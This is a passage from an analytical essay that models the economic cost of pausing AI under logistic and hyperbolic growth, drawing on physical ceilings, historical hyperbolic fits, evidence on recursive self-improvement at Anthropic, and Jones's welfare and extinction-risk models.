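Suppose an economy produces 100 a year and would stay at 100 without AI. AI adds a gain that follows a logistic curve with a ceiling of 900, a steepness of 0.4 and a midpoint 20 years from now, so total output rises from 100 toward 1,000. A tenfold rise is not extreme for writing on AI and growth. *The Industrial Explosion* suggests that AI systems directing human workers could raise physical output that much within a few years, before robots replace the workers. In the formulas below, K is the ceiling on the gain alone, 900, and y0 is today's gain, 0.3.

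| Year | Original output | Output after a one-year delay | Output gap | Gap as a share of original output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 116 | 111 | 5 | 4.5% |
| 15 | 207 | 175 | 32 | 16% |
| 20 | 550 | 461 | 89 | 16% |
| 25 | 893 | 849 | 44 | 4.9% |
| 30 | 984 | 976 | 8 | 0.8% |
| 40 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.01% |

The percentage gap between the two paths more than triples between years 10 and 15, peaks at about 19% around year 18, and is below 1% by year 30. Someone who compared the paths only in years 10 and 15 might expect the gap to keep widening.

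### The size of the gap

The original curve has its midpoint at t_m and the delayed curve has its midpoint at t_m + D. The gap is largest halfway between the two, at t_m + D/2, where it equals:

largest gap = K × tanh(kD/4)

The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, is close to its argument when the argument is small, and it never exceeds 1. For a short delay, the largest gap is therefore about K × kD/4, the delay multiplied by the steepest slope. In the example, the largest gap is 89.7 and occurs halfway through year 20. A ten-year delay would produce a largest gap of 685, but the slope approximation gives 900, the economy's entire gain.

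Under a pure shift, the total undiscounted loss is K × D, whatever the curve's steepness or midpoint. This is the area between the two curves: the delayed curve reaches every level between zero and K exactly D years late, so the gap is D wide at every height. For a one-year delay the total is 900, or nine years of present output, and about 96% of it falls within ten years of the peak.

Strictly, K × D is the area between two complete logistic curves, which differ slightly even before the pause begins. The area counted only from today, with output flat during the pause, is D × (K − y0), which is the limit for any path that settles at a ceiling. The two areas differ by 0.3 here.

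### The discounted cost

As in the general formula, the cost is a present value, here that of the gain, multiplied by 1 − e^(−rD). To find the present value, substitute u = e^(−k(t − t_m)). The integral of the discounted gain over all dates becomes K × e^(−r·t_m)/k multiplied by a standard integral:

∫ u^(r/k − 1)/(1 + u) du = π/sin(πr/k), from u = 0 to infinity

The cost is therefore:

cost = K × (1 − e^(−rD)) × e^(−r·t_m) × (π/k)/sin(πr/k)

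At a discount rate of 3%, the one-year delay costs about 491, a little over half of the undiscounted loss.

The formula works only if r is below k, because it includes the distant past. Further back in time, the gain shrinks and the discount factor grows, so the total is finite only if the gain shrinks faster than the factor grows. Calculating the cost doesn't require counting the past, so the general formula from today onwards still works when r is above k.

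Delaying a single jump of 900 in year 20 by one year would cost 487, less than 1% below the logistic figure. The gradual climb makes little difference because the early gains, which discounting shrinks less, roughly balance the late ones. When estimating the cost of a delay, an accurate midpoint is therefore much more important than an accurate steepness.

Moving the midpoint from year 20 to year 30 lowers the discounted loss from 491 to 364. It falls to 200 for a midpoint in year 50 and to 45 for one in year 100, although the undiscounted loss is about 900 in every case.

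Doubling the ceiling while keeping the midpoint fixed doubles the cost of a delay, but it also means more growth in the early years, including a larger gain today. If two forecasters agree about the early years but not the ceiling, the one with the higher ceiling must therefore expect a later midpoint. With k at 0.4, a ceiling ten times higher makes the midpoint about six years later, and the cost of a one-year delay rises 8.4-fold, to about 4,130. Early data would hardly help to settle which forecaster is right, because the two curves are almost identical until the lower one starts to bend.

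### A bounded gain in a growing economy

The example assumes no growth apart from AI. Suppose instead that the rest of the economy grows by 2% a year whatever happens to AI, and that AI multiplies its output by a factor that rises from almost 1 to 10 along the same logistic curve:

y(t) = 100 × e^(0.02t) × (1 + 9/(1 + e^(−0.4(t − 20))))

If a pause delays only the multiplier, the percentage gap is the same as in the table. The absolute gap is larger, because the gain multiplies a bigger economy, and it peaks at about 135 before closing. In the later years, the percentage gap shrinks at about k while the economy grows at g, so the absolute gap closes if k is greater than g. If businesses took up AI so slowly that k was only 1%, the percentage gap would still close, but the absolute gap would keep widening.

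Growth in the rest of the economy offsets part of the discount rate. Replacing r with r − g in the logistic formula gives a discounted cost of about 734 at a 3% discount rate, compared with 491 without that growth. If r equals g, the cost is finite, at 900, because the delayed economy catches up. With permanent exponential growth, it was infinite.

The economy catches up with its original path only if the pause doesn't affect growth from other sources. A pause that set the whole economy back by a year would cost about 2,380, more than three times as much, because the economy would also stay about 2% below its original path forever. Someone who thinks AI will bring a large but limited gain can therefore believe that a pause has a high temporary cost but not the lasting cost that Krier's argument depends on.

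### How high the physical ceilings are

A ceiling of ten times present output was only an assumption. Physical limits on growth exist too, and most of them lie much higher.

Almost all the energy that people use ends up as heat. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, put this waste heat at about 0.04 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface, which is negligible beside the 2.7 watts from the greenhouse gases that people have added. They treat the planet as a body that has to radiate away all the energy it receives. Because radiation rises with the fourth power of temperature, waste heat of Q watts per square metre warms the surface by:

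warming = 288 × ((1 + Q/238)^(1/4) − 1)

The Earth's average surface temperature is 288 kelvin, and the planet absorbs about 238 watts of sunlight per square metre. According to Balbi and Lingam, rapid warming of 6 degrees might make biodiversity collapse worldwide, and warming of 42 degrees could make the planet start to lose its water. Solving for Q puts these thresholds at about 500 and 4,300 times present energy use.

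Solar power adds less heat, because most of the sunlight would have warmed the ground anyway. The extra heat comes from light the surface would have reflected, and is at best about 30% of the power generated. That raises the 6-degree threshold to about 1,700 times present energy use. Perfect panels covering the entire planet would supply 8,500 times present use and warm it by about 27 degrees.

*How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), which Forethought labels a rough research note, gives a lower estimate of 3,000 times for solar power on Earth. Capturing all the Sun's energy from space would add another factor of a billion. The table shows how long energy use would take to reach each ceiling if it grew by 2% a year.

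| Ceiling | Multiple of present energy use | Years away at 2% growth |
|---|---|---|
| 6 degrees of warming from waste heat | 500 | 310 |
| 6 degrees of warming, solar power only | 1,700 | 370 |
| Solar power on Earth, Forethought's estimate | 3,000 | 400 |
| 42 degrees of warming from waste heat | 4,300 | 420 |
| All sunlight reaching the Earth | 8,500 | 450 |
| All the Sun's energy | 3 trillion | 1,440 |

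In Scientific American's *Growth Has an Expiration Date*, the physicist Tom Murphy extends the same growth rate to the whole Milky Way and finds that energy use would match the output of its 100 billion stars within 2,500 years. Light takes about 100,000 years to cross the galaxy, so nobody could collect that energy in time. Even if a civilisation expanded in every direction at the speed of light, the volume it filled would grow only with the cube of time. Its growth rate would be 2% a year after 150 years and 0.3% a year after 1,000 years.

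The amount of matter on Earth sets a more distant limit. The Earth contains roughly 10^50 atoms, so after about 5,800 years of 2% growth, each atom would have to support as much output as the whole world economy produces now.

Most of these are ceilings on energy, and output could rise further if each unit of energy produced more. An article from UC San Diego about Murphy's work describes the usual reply from economists, that growth in money terms can continue because it can be "decoupled" from physical resources. Murphy accepts that efficiency, new technology and a shift towards services all help, but he argues that each has limits. He says his calculations of a boiling Earth show only that growth in energy use has to stop, and are not predictions. If the economy needed a tenth as much energy per unit of output, the output ceiling would be ten times higher, allowing another 115 years of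 2% growth.

Forethought estimates that chips could perform about three million times as many operations per joule before they reach Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information. Better software might add a factor of a trillion. But economic output would not necessarily grow as much as computation, since people also want food, buildings and transport.

None of these ceilings changes the cost of a delay much if growth stays at 2%. In the exponential example, a one-year delay cost 197 at a 3% discount rate. It would cost 188 if growth stopped 310 years from now, at 500 times present output.

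With fast growth, however, the ceiling largely determines the cost. Without a ceiling, growth of 20% a year gave an infinite cost at a 5% discount rate. If that growth stops at ten times present output, a one-year delay costs about 600, or six years of present output. If it stops at 500 times, the cost is about 13,600. An economy growing by 70% a year, as in *AI 2040*, would reach 500 times its present size in under 12 years. Hyperbolic growth would reach that size even sooner, so a ceiling is even more necessary when modelling it.

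A logistic path also assumes that the economy slows smoothly as it approaches the limit, but waste heat need not cause a smooth slowdown. Energy use could pass the 6-degree threshold and then fall as the damage mounted. A delay would then postpone some of the harm as well as the gains.

### Bottlenecks in the economy

Economic bottlenecks may hold output back long before physical limits do, and some of them slow growth without lowering the ceiling. *The AI Industrial Explosion* identifies electricity generation as the slowest sector to expand in an economy that runs on solar power. New generating capacity takes 1.6 years to recoup what went into it, much longer than in any other sector. Fossil fuels would allow faster growth but would produce vast emissions.

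Such a power shortage lowers k and moves the midpoint later. If it moved the midpoint in the worked example from year 20 to year 30, a one-year delay to AI would cost 364 at a 3% discount rate instead of 491. The undiscounted cost would still be 900, because output would eventually reach the same level.

Other bottlenecks lower the ceiling itself. Suppose that people have to do a tenth of the work behind every product, perhaps because customers insist on it or the law requires it. Even if AI did the other nine-tenths instantly and for nothing, the same workforce could produce at most ten times as much as before. This economic ceiling is one-fiftieth of the lowest physical ceiling in the table, and it would cut the cost of a delay accordingly. Unlike a ceiling set by how much heat the Earth radiates, it could also be changed by law. Halving the share of work reserved for people would double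 the ceiling.

The physical limits are too distant to determine how high the ceiling is. Forecasters who expect a modest ceiling therefore need an argument about which tasks will always need people, and those who expect a very high one need to explain why no such task will become a bottleneck.

### The dispute over plateaus

If output or welfare eventually levels off, a delay seems to make no difference to anyone who lives after that. Christiano (2013), in *How useful is “Progress”?*, makes the same argument about speeding progress up. Faster progress changes when humanity reaches its final state but not what that state is, so it does little good unless reaching it sooner matters. He expects progress to end long before human history does, so faster progress would benefit only a small share of everyone who will ever live.

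The gap closes in the worked example too, where the two economies are almost identical by year 40. But the total loss is still K × D, however long ago the gap closed, so the gap on a late date does not measure it. Ord similarly replies that advancing progress by a year swaps one year at the present level for an extra year at the final level, provided that the date of humanity's end stays the same. If civilisation has by then spread across billions of billions of worlds, that extra year could be worth an enormous amount.

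Ord and Christiano disagree less than this suggests. Ord accepts that the value of an advance depends on the plateau's height, not its length. If humanity spends a million years at the plateau, a year's delay loses about a millionth of the total. If later years count as much as earlier ones, a pause would then be worth the wait if it raised the chance of reaching the plateau by more than about one in a million. Christiano is right that the loss is small compared with the whole future. But it can still be huge compared with anything in the present, and most people make that comparison when they ask what we would lose by pausing.

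In their 2019 working paper *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill argue that the gain from faster progress depends directly on the height of the plateau. If population and people's capacity for wellbeing stay close to today's, they expect wellbeing to level off within a few thousand years, and the gain is modest. In their other case, 10^17 people live lives ten times as good as today's, so one extra year of that civilisation is worth more than 100,000 times the total lifetime value of everyone now alive. That figure is cautious, because ten billion people living for a century each would make the ratio about a million. Their 2021 revision no longer has a section on advancing progress.

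In the second case, total value rises to 100 million times that of today's population of ten billion. A larger population accounts for a factor of ten million, and better lives for a factor of ten. Someone who cares about the average quality of life, but not the number of people, would therefore put the ceiling at ten times the present level. For them, postponing this future by a year loses the equivalent of nine years of life at today's standard, the same ratio as in the worked example.

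## Hyperbolic growth and the evidence for it

Growth on a hyperbolic path speeds up as output gets larger, unlike growth on a logistic path, which slows. Long-run history gives some support for hyperbolic growth, but growth in recent decades has been slower than that pattern implies. The case for expecting hyperbolic growth in the future now depends mainly on AI.

### The hyperbolic equation

The equation is:

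dy/dt = a × y^(1 + ε)

Here a is a constant, and ε measures how strongly the growth rate depends on the size of the economy. Dividing both sides by y gives a growth rate of a × y^ε. If ε is zero, the growth rate is always a, so growth is exponential. If ε is 1, doubling output doubles the growth rate.

The equation is easiest to solve for y^(−ε) instead of y. The rate of change of y^(−ε) is −ε × y^(−ε − 1) × dy/dt, which comes to −εa. Since this is constant, y^(−ε) falls in a straight line until it reaches zero, and at that date, t*, output is infinite. If g0 is today's growth rate, the solution is:

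y(t) = y0 × (1 − t/t*)^(−1/ε), where t* = 1/(ε × g0)

growth rate at time t = 1/(ε × (t* − t))

If ε is 1 and growth today is 3% a year, the singularity is about 33 years away (1/0.03). The table compares this path with steady 3% growth.

| Year | Output, hyperbolic | Growth rate, hyperbolic | Output at a steady 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 3% | 100 |
| 10 | 143 | 4.3% | 135 |
| 20 | 250 | 7.5% | 182 |
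| 30 | 1,000 | 30% | 246 |
| 33 | 10,000 | 300% | 269 |

After ten years the hyperbolic economy is only 6% larger than the exponential one, a difference that a few good years could explain. The hyperbolic economy first doubles in 16.7 years, then in 8.3, then in 4.2. Because each doubling takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many fit into 33 years.

The date of the singularity depends heavily on ε. With the same 3% growth today, it is 67 years away if ε is 0.5 and 333 years away if ε is 0.1. Any positive ε eventually produces a singularity. Real output cannot be infinite, so the formula implies at most that growth would become extremely fast before a physical limit or something else stopped it.

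### Why growth might rise with size

The usual explanation is that larger societies have more ideas. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, Roodman (2020) notes that a person with a better way to grow wheat can tell others about it, whereas a virus particle with a useful mutation cannot pass it on to particles elsewhere. Until about 1800, most people lived barely above subsistence, so better farming mainly led to more people, who then had more ideas.

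This loop can produce the hyperbolic equation. Suppose technology improves at a percentage rate proportional to population, and the number of people it can feed rises in proportion to the level of technology. Population then grows at a percentage rate proportional to its own size, which is the equation with ε equal to 1.

Roodman notes that over roughly the last century, women in most of the world have had fewer children while living standards have risen. Extra output now raises incomes instead of population, so it adds fewer potential inventors than it used to. New ideas may also be getting harder to find. Either change weakens the loop, and if ε falls to zero or below, growth stops accelerating.

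### What the historical fits found

In 1960, the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues fitted a hyperbola to world population since the birth of Jesus. *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (Yakovenko, 2025) gives their formula for population as roughly 180 billion divided by the number of years left until 2026. The 1960 paper jokingly dated "doomsday" to Friday, 13 November 2026, as 13 November was von Foerster's birthday.

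That date has now passed. The formula gives more than 50 billion people for the middle of 2023, when the world had about 8 billion. The fit began to fail within a decade of publication. The formula implies that population should have been growing by nearly 4% a year by 2000, but Roodman reports that the growth rate peaked at 2.1% in 1968 and has since halved.

*Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* (Johansen and Sornette, 2001) uses world population and output from year 0 to 1998, and stock market indices such as the Dow Jones from 1790. The data are so noisy that many combinations of exponent and singularity date fit almost equally well. Johansen and Sornette therefore fixed the date in advance and plotted each series against the time left until then, using logarithmic scales on which a hyperbolic path is a straight line. For population, 2030, 2040 and 2050 all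 captured the acceleration.

When they estimated the date of the singularity from the data, they got 2078 for population and 2068 for the Dow Jones. They then added oscillations that become more frequent as the singularity approaches, and concluded that both population and the economy pointed to 2052, plus or minus ten years. That margin looks too narrow, because the curve without oscillations gave a date 26 years later for population. For the economic series, they also fitted the curve to the logarithm of output. This implies even faster growth than the hyperbolic equation, so it does not test that equation directly.

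Johansen and Sornette thought a singularity in the formula signalled an abrupt change of regime, not that anything would become infinite. They thought the peak in population growth around 1970 suggested the change had already begun. Their claim is hard to refute because it is compatible both with growth that keeps accelerating until 2052 and with growth that slows decades earlier.

Roodman studied world output from 10,000 BCE, when he puts it at $1.6 billion (4 million people living on $400 each), to 2019, when it was $73.6 trillion. To allow for chance, he added random shocks to the hyperbolic equation, so that a plague or an invention could alter everything that followed. In one simulated history, growth explodes by 3000 BCE, and in others it has not exploded by the year 5000.

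Roodman's simulations, which start from 2019, give a median date of 2047 for the singularity, with a 95% confidence range of 16 years either way. They put the chance that output never becomes infinite at 1 in 10^69. That is far too confident for a claim about the real economy, and Roodman acknowledges that his simulations leave out uncertainty about whether the model has the right structure.

He also checked the model against history. For each date, he fitted it only to earlier data, simulated many paths up to that date, and ranked actual output among them. If the model were correct, the rankings would be spread evenly from low to high. Instead, output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above 90% of the simulations, and all four rankings since 1990 were low. The Industrial Revolution was a bigger break than the model allows for, and recent growth has been slower and steadier than it predicts.

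Recent growth has been below the rate on Roodman's curve. The curve puts output at $500 trillion ten years before the singularity and $30.7 quadrillion one year before, which implies an ε of about 0.56. In 2019, 28 years before the singularity, output on the curve was growing by 6.4% a year. Actual output doubled between 2000 and 2019, growing by about 3.7% a year. Starting from that growth rate in 2019, the same ε would put the singularity in the late 2060s, about 20 years later than Roodman's date.

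Yakovenko used a simpler test on population data up to 2023. If ε is 1, one divided by population falls in a straight line to zero at t*. He found such a line only from about 1700 to 2000, and extending it would put the singularity in 2030. Growth before 1700 was far slower, and if that pattern had continued, the world would now have about 0.8 billion people. He attributes the change to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels.

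Since 2000, population has fallen below the hyperbola. Yakovenko therefore replaced it with a curve that peaks at 8.23 billion in 2030. His formula always puts the peak at the date where the singularity would have been, so 2030 is not an independent estimate of when population will peak. The predicted maximum is only 2% above the 2023 population. His evidence that hyperbolic growth has ended is much stronger than his evidence for the forecast.

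If Yakovenko is right, fast hyperbolic growth was a 300-year episode with a particular cause, and history gives little reason to expect it to resume by itself. Roodman is less sure, pointing out that earlier slowdowns ended in bursts of innovation and that nobody can tell whether this one will.

### How AI could restore the feedback

The old loop depended on output producing more people. If AI systems can do research, output can produce more researchers without a change in birth rates. A richer economy buys more chips, the chips run more AI researchers, and their ideas make the economy richer. In the plain-language article *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues argue that abundant machine intelligence could speed up both the production of goods and technological progress outside AI.

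*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) presents a formal model with a technological loop, in which progress in one research sector helps the others, and an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns, as new ideas become harder to find.

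Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, give the condition in mathematical form. For every pair of stocks in the model, such as software quality and computing power, they ask how much a 1% rise in one stock would increase the yearly additions to the other. Put these percentages in a matrix, M, which also includes the effect of each stock on its own growth. Growth accelerates by itself if:

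largest eigenvalue of M > 1

The largest eigenvalue measures the combined strength of all the loops. With a single stock, it is the percentage increase in yearly additions from a 1% rise in that stock. In the hyperbolic equation it equals 1 + ε, so the condition is ε > 0.

Suppose a 1% improvement in either software or chips raises further progress in that field by 0.6% and progress in the other by 0.5%. Neither field could sustain an acceleration alone, because 0.6% is less than 1%. But a 1% improvement in both raises progress in each by 1.1%, so together they produce a singularity. If the effect of each field on the other were 0.3% instead of 0.5%, the total would be 0.9% and growth would gradually slow.

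In a simple simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues find that a singularity occurs within six years if AI fully automates software research and automation in other sectors reaches 5%. The 5% is modest, but full automation of software research is a very strong assumption. The simulation does not show whether or when this automation will happen.

Trammell and Korinek review the economics of advanced AI and find that fully automating production, so that machines can build more machines, would raise growth dramatically under a wide range of assumptions. They are more cautious about automating research, which would speed this up but might not bring it about by itself. Their finding is compatible with the simulation by Davidson and colleagues because that simulation also includes some automation outside software and the reinvestment of higher output.

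### The bottleneck argument

The main objection is that the tasks AI cannot do can stop growth from accelerating, as well as cap output. As machines make some tasks cheap, the remaining tasks account for more and more of the cost, and growth depends on how fast productivity in those tasks improves. Aghion, Jones and Jones made this argument in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), where they also worked out when automation could make growth explode.

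Benjamin Jones applied the argument to research in 2025. As Cunningham and colleagues summarise it, if computing power for AI researchers grows much faster than the number of human researchers, each additional unit of computing power becomes less useful.

Suppose a research project takes 100 hours, half for writing code and half for running experiments. If AI makes the coding ten times faster, the project takes 55 hours. If AI makes it a hundred times faster, the project takes 50.5. Faster coding alone can never make research more than twice as fast, because the experiments still take 50 hours. The feedback also weakens as coding gets faster. At first, a 1% cut in coding time shortens the project by 0.5%, but after the tenfold improvement, a further 1% cut shortens it by less than 0.1%.

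AI research may have several such bottlenecks. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and better models may need more good training data than anyone has. Cunningham and colleagues also cite evidence from Gundlach and colleagues (2025) that algorithms have improved by a factor of 2.5 a year for large training runs but only 1.5 for small ones. If many of the gains appear only at large scale, even a large number of new algorithms would be of limited use until developers had enough chips for large training runs.

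Davidson and colleagues reply that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if AI takes over further tasks quickly enough. In the example, AI would also have to shorten the 50 hours of experiments, perhaps by predicting which ones are worth running. So both sides can agree on the arithmetic of bottlenecks but disagree about how quickly they will disappear.

Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* argues that putting more computing power and AI agents onto a problem leads to more wasted and repeated work. It predicts that AI will become central to developing new AI, but that progress will look in retrospect more like a straight line than an exponential curve.

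### How strong the feedback is in 2026

In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues judged that the feedback loops in AI research were "not currently strong enough" for self-sustaining acceleration. By this they mean that AI progress would keep speeding up even if the number of human researchers and the amount of computing power stayed the same. Leaving out the slower economic loops, their condition is:

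return to research × effect of capability on research × effect of algorithms on capability > 1

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Efficiency and effort are both estimated to have roughly tripled each year, which gives a value of 1. Capability is measured with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests into one score. Making algorithms 2.7 times as efficient adds about 6.5 points to a model's score.

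That leaves the effect of capability on research, for which they have almost no direct evidence. The condition holds if each extra point on the index raises research productivity by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so for the condition to hold, switching from 4.7 to 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's research at least about 15% more productive.

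For a rough estimate of the actual effect, they look back to February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Models have gained 16 points since then, and Anthropic's engineers have reported that AI makes them four times as productive, which works out to a productivity gain of about 9% per point. A gain of 15% per point would have made them nearly 12 times as productive.

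Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high, which would put the feedback even further below the threshold. But 9% is an average over a year and a half, and they think the effect is growing. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used for internal AI coding grew 100-fold in six months. In a note for METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, two of the paper's authors called the calibration "very loose" and said they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

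METR published newer evidence on 5 November, in an investigation of Anthropic. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that METR spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data, including test scores for three unreleased models. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, though the figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI in research.

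METR ruled out a faster increase in training compute as the cause. It also found no conclusive evidence of major obstacles to progress over the next year, according to *Inteligența artificială începe să-și accelereze propria dezvoltare*, a Romanian news report from Știrile ProTV. But it concluded that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the key stages of training without human help, so the full automation assumed in the six-year simulation is still some way off.

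Outsiders cannot check the 80% figure because Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind it. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, also points out that Anthropic commissioned the report, that METR has close ties to the industry it monitors, and that the report appeared shortly before Anthropic's planned share listing. These are reasons to give the 80% less weight than a result that others could reproduce, though they do not show that it is wrong.

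Even if METR's estimates are correct, a doubling of pace is not enough to show hyperbolic growth. In the model used by Cunningham and colleagues, feedback too weak to sustain itself still multiplies the effect of hiring more people and buying more chips. They roughly estimate the strength of the feedback at about 0.56, below the threshold of 1 at which it would sustain itself. If the numbers of people and chips kept growing at the same rate, algorithmic progress would eventually be 1/(1 − 0.56), or 2.3, times as fast as without feedback, and would then stay at that pace.

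On a hyperbolic path, the pace keeps rising. The test scores that METR examined follow a line that becomes about twice as steep around October 2025, which looks more like a change from one steady pace to another. But a year is too short to tell the two apart, since a hyperbolic path can look almost exponential for a long time.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, finds that if the acceleration compounded, a naive extrapolation would imply superintelligence within a year. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the report or see the unredacted version. She thinks Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress", which is twice the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much to the research. Anthropic has said only that it "may imminently meet" this threshold.

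Faster progress in AI would also have to reach the rest of the economy before y(t) became hyperbolic. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to accelerate first at tasks whose results are easy to check, such as coding and mathematics, and they warn that it could improve rapidly at AI research but more slowly at most other work. They cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives. Nine-tenths reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment in the past three years, and on average the executives expected it to raise their firm's output by 0.8% over the next three years.

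## The output gap when a hyperbolic path is shifted

If output follows a hyperbola, a delay of D years moves the singularity from t* to t* + D. At t*, output is infinite in the original economy but still finite in the delayed one. Taken literally, the model implies that any delay, even of a single day, causes an infinite loss of output.

### How the gap grows

Let s be the time left before the original singularity, so that s = t* − t. Once the pause is over, output on the two paths is:

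y(t) = y0 × (t*/s)^(1/ε)

y_D(t) = y0 × (t*/(s + D))^(1/ε)

Dividing the second by the first gives the delayed economy's share of original output:

share = (s/(s + D))^(1/ε)

The share approaches zero as s approaches zero. When the time left equals the delay, the share is 1/2 if ε = 1 and 1/4 if ε = 0.5.

In the table, today's output is 1 and is growing at 3% a year, and ε is 1, so the singularity is 33.3 years away. The delay is one year.

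| Time left before t* | Original output | Delayed output | Output gap | Delayed economy's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 1.67 | 1.59 | 0.08 | 95% |
| 5 years | 6.7 | 5.6 | 1.1 | 83% |
| 1 year | 33 | 17 | 17 | 50% |
| 0.1 years | 333 | 30 | 303 | 9% |
| 0.01 years | 3,333 | 33 | 3,300 | 1% |

At t* the delayed economy's output is 33 times today's and growing by 100% a year. Its share collapses because the original economy is growing even faster.

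A shorter delay makes the gap smaller on any given date, but the gap still grows without limit as t* approaches. With a one-day delay, the gap equals today's entire output about 110 days before t* and reaches 1,000 times today's output three days before t*.

### Adding up the gaps

The total output lost before t* can be finite even though the gap becomes infinite at t*. Near t*, the gap nearly equals the original path's output, which rises in proportion to s^(−1/ε). The area under that curve is finite if ε is greater than 1 and infinite otherwise. If ε is 2 and growth today is still 3%, the singularity is 16.7 years away, and a one-year delay reduces total output before then by only 7.2 times today's annual output.

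If ε is 1, the total is infinite, but it builds up remarkably slowly. With today's output as 1, the total lost by the time s years are left is:

loss so far = t* × ln((s + D)/s) − D

For a one-year delay, the cumulative loss is 22 years of today's output when the original path is one year from infinite output, and 575 years when it is one second away. Each further tenfold cut in the remaining time adds about 77 years. The loss therefore becomes infinite only in the last second, when the formula puts output at more than a billion times today's level.

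The total grows faster if ε is below 1, as it is in the fits to world output. Roodman's curve implied about 0.56. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto, 2025) uses 0.5 for world output and 1 for population.

Discounting does not make the infinite sum finite, because t* is a finite date. An amount due in 33.3 years counts for 37% of its face value at a 3% discount rate, and for about one part in 117,000 at Commey's 35%. Both weights are above zero, so the discounted sum is still infinite.

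On an exponential path, discounting works if r is above g, because extremely high output arrives only in the distant future, when the weights are tiny. Solow (1994), in *Perspectives on Growth Theory*, distinguished a quantity that will eventually pass any limit from one that will do so "before Christmas". In his example, a country invests a tenth of its output, and a 20% rise in its capital raises output by slightly more than 21%. This corresponds to an ε of only 0.05, yet output becomes infinite in about 200 years.

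The loss before t* is only part of the cost, even when it is finite. For the D years after t*, the delayed economy still has finite output, but the hyperbola gives no usable figure for the original economy's output. The general formula for the cost of a shift therefore fails for every positive ε.

### Welfare at a singularity

Infinite output would matter less if there were a limit to how much people could benefit from it. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how much risk of human extinction would be worth taking for the growth AI might bring, including a singularity. His answer depends heavily on how utility rises with consumption.

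Jones uses a standard family of utility functions, in which γ measures how quickly extra consumption becomes less useful. If c is consumption per person as a multiple of today's, then:

u(c) = ū + ln(c), if γ = 1

u(c) = ū − c^(1 − γ)/(γ − 1), if γ is greater than 1

He gives death a utility of zero and chooses the constant ū so that a year of life in the United States, valued at about $250,000, is worth six times a year's consumption of about $40,000. This makes utility today 6. If γ is 1, utility rises without limit as consumption grows, but if γ is 2, utility is 7 − 1/c and reaches only 7 even with infinite consumption.

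Apply both versions to the one-year delay, with a constant population and consumption that rises in line with output. Under the logarithmic version, the gap in utility still goes to infinity at t*, but so slowly that the total before t* is finite for any ε:

loss before t* = (D/ε) × (1 + ln(t*/D))

This is 4.5 units per person in the example, equivalent to nine months of life at Jones's valuation, or over two years at Clancy's 2 units for a healthy year. But during the year after t*, only people on the original path have infinite utility, so the total loss is again infinite.

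Jones finds a similar result for risk. If γ is 1 or less, an immediate singularity is worth any risk of extinction short of certainty, a conclusion he considers unappealing. Under logarithmic utility, a one-day delay causes an infinite loss, but a one-in-a-billion cut in the risk of extinction brings an infinite gain, because it raises the chance of reaching the singularity. The model therefore can't be used to judge whether a pause that lowers the risk is worthwhile.

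When γ is 2, utility stays finite even though output becomes infinite at t*. With ε equal to 1, 1/y falls linearly to zero at t*, so utility rises linearly from 6 to 7 and then stays there. A one-year delay lowers utility by 0.03 units in each year until t*, and the gap closes over the following year. The total loss is D × (7 − 6), or 1 unit per person, which is worth one year of today's consumption or two months of life.

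The general formula also applies with utility in place of output. Discounting future welfare at 3% a year gives a loss of 0.62 units.

Physicists call a singularity a coordinate singularity if it vanishes when the same thing is measured differently. Ord (2026) applies this idea to AI in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. If a system's average time between mistakes goes to infinity on some date, its reliability reaches 100% on that date, which is possible. Similarly, if utility has an upper bound, infinite output means that welfare reaches its maximum. Taking logarithms does not remove the singularity, because the logarithm of a quantity that grows without limit also grows without limit.

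Jones's estimates show that a singularity adds little when utility is bounded. The table gives the highest one-time risk of extinction worth taking to raise growth from 2% to 10% a year, or to have infinite consumption immediately.

| γ | Growth of 10% a year | Immediate singularity |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% |

In Stanford GSB Insights' *What Point Do We Decide AI's Risks Outweigh Its Promise* (2024), Jones said that growth of 10% a year "would be just as good as a singularity". This is roughly true in the lower two rows but not in the first.

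An upper bound on the benefit of consumption does not limit the benefit of longer lives. Jones also considers a singularity that halves the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year, which doubles life expectancy to 200 years. The acceptable risk then rises from 7.1% to 30% when γ is 2.

Longer lives would also account for most of the loss from a delay. If this singularity were available now, each person would lose about 1 unit in consumption by waiting a year. They would also face an extra 0.5% chance of dying and losing 200 years at 7 units a year, which is an expected loss of another 7 units without discounting. The bound applies to each person separately, so total welfare could still rise without limit if higher output supported more people.

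### A hyperbola that stops at a ceiling

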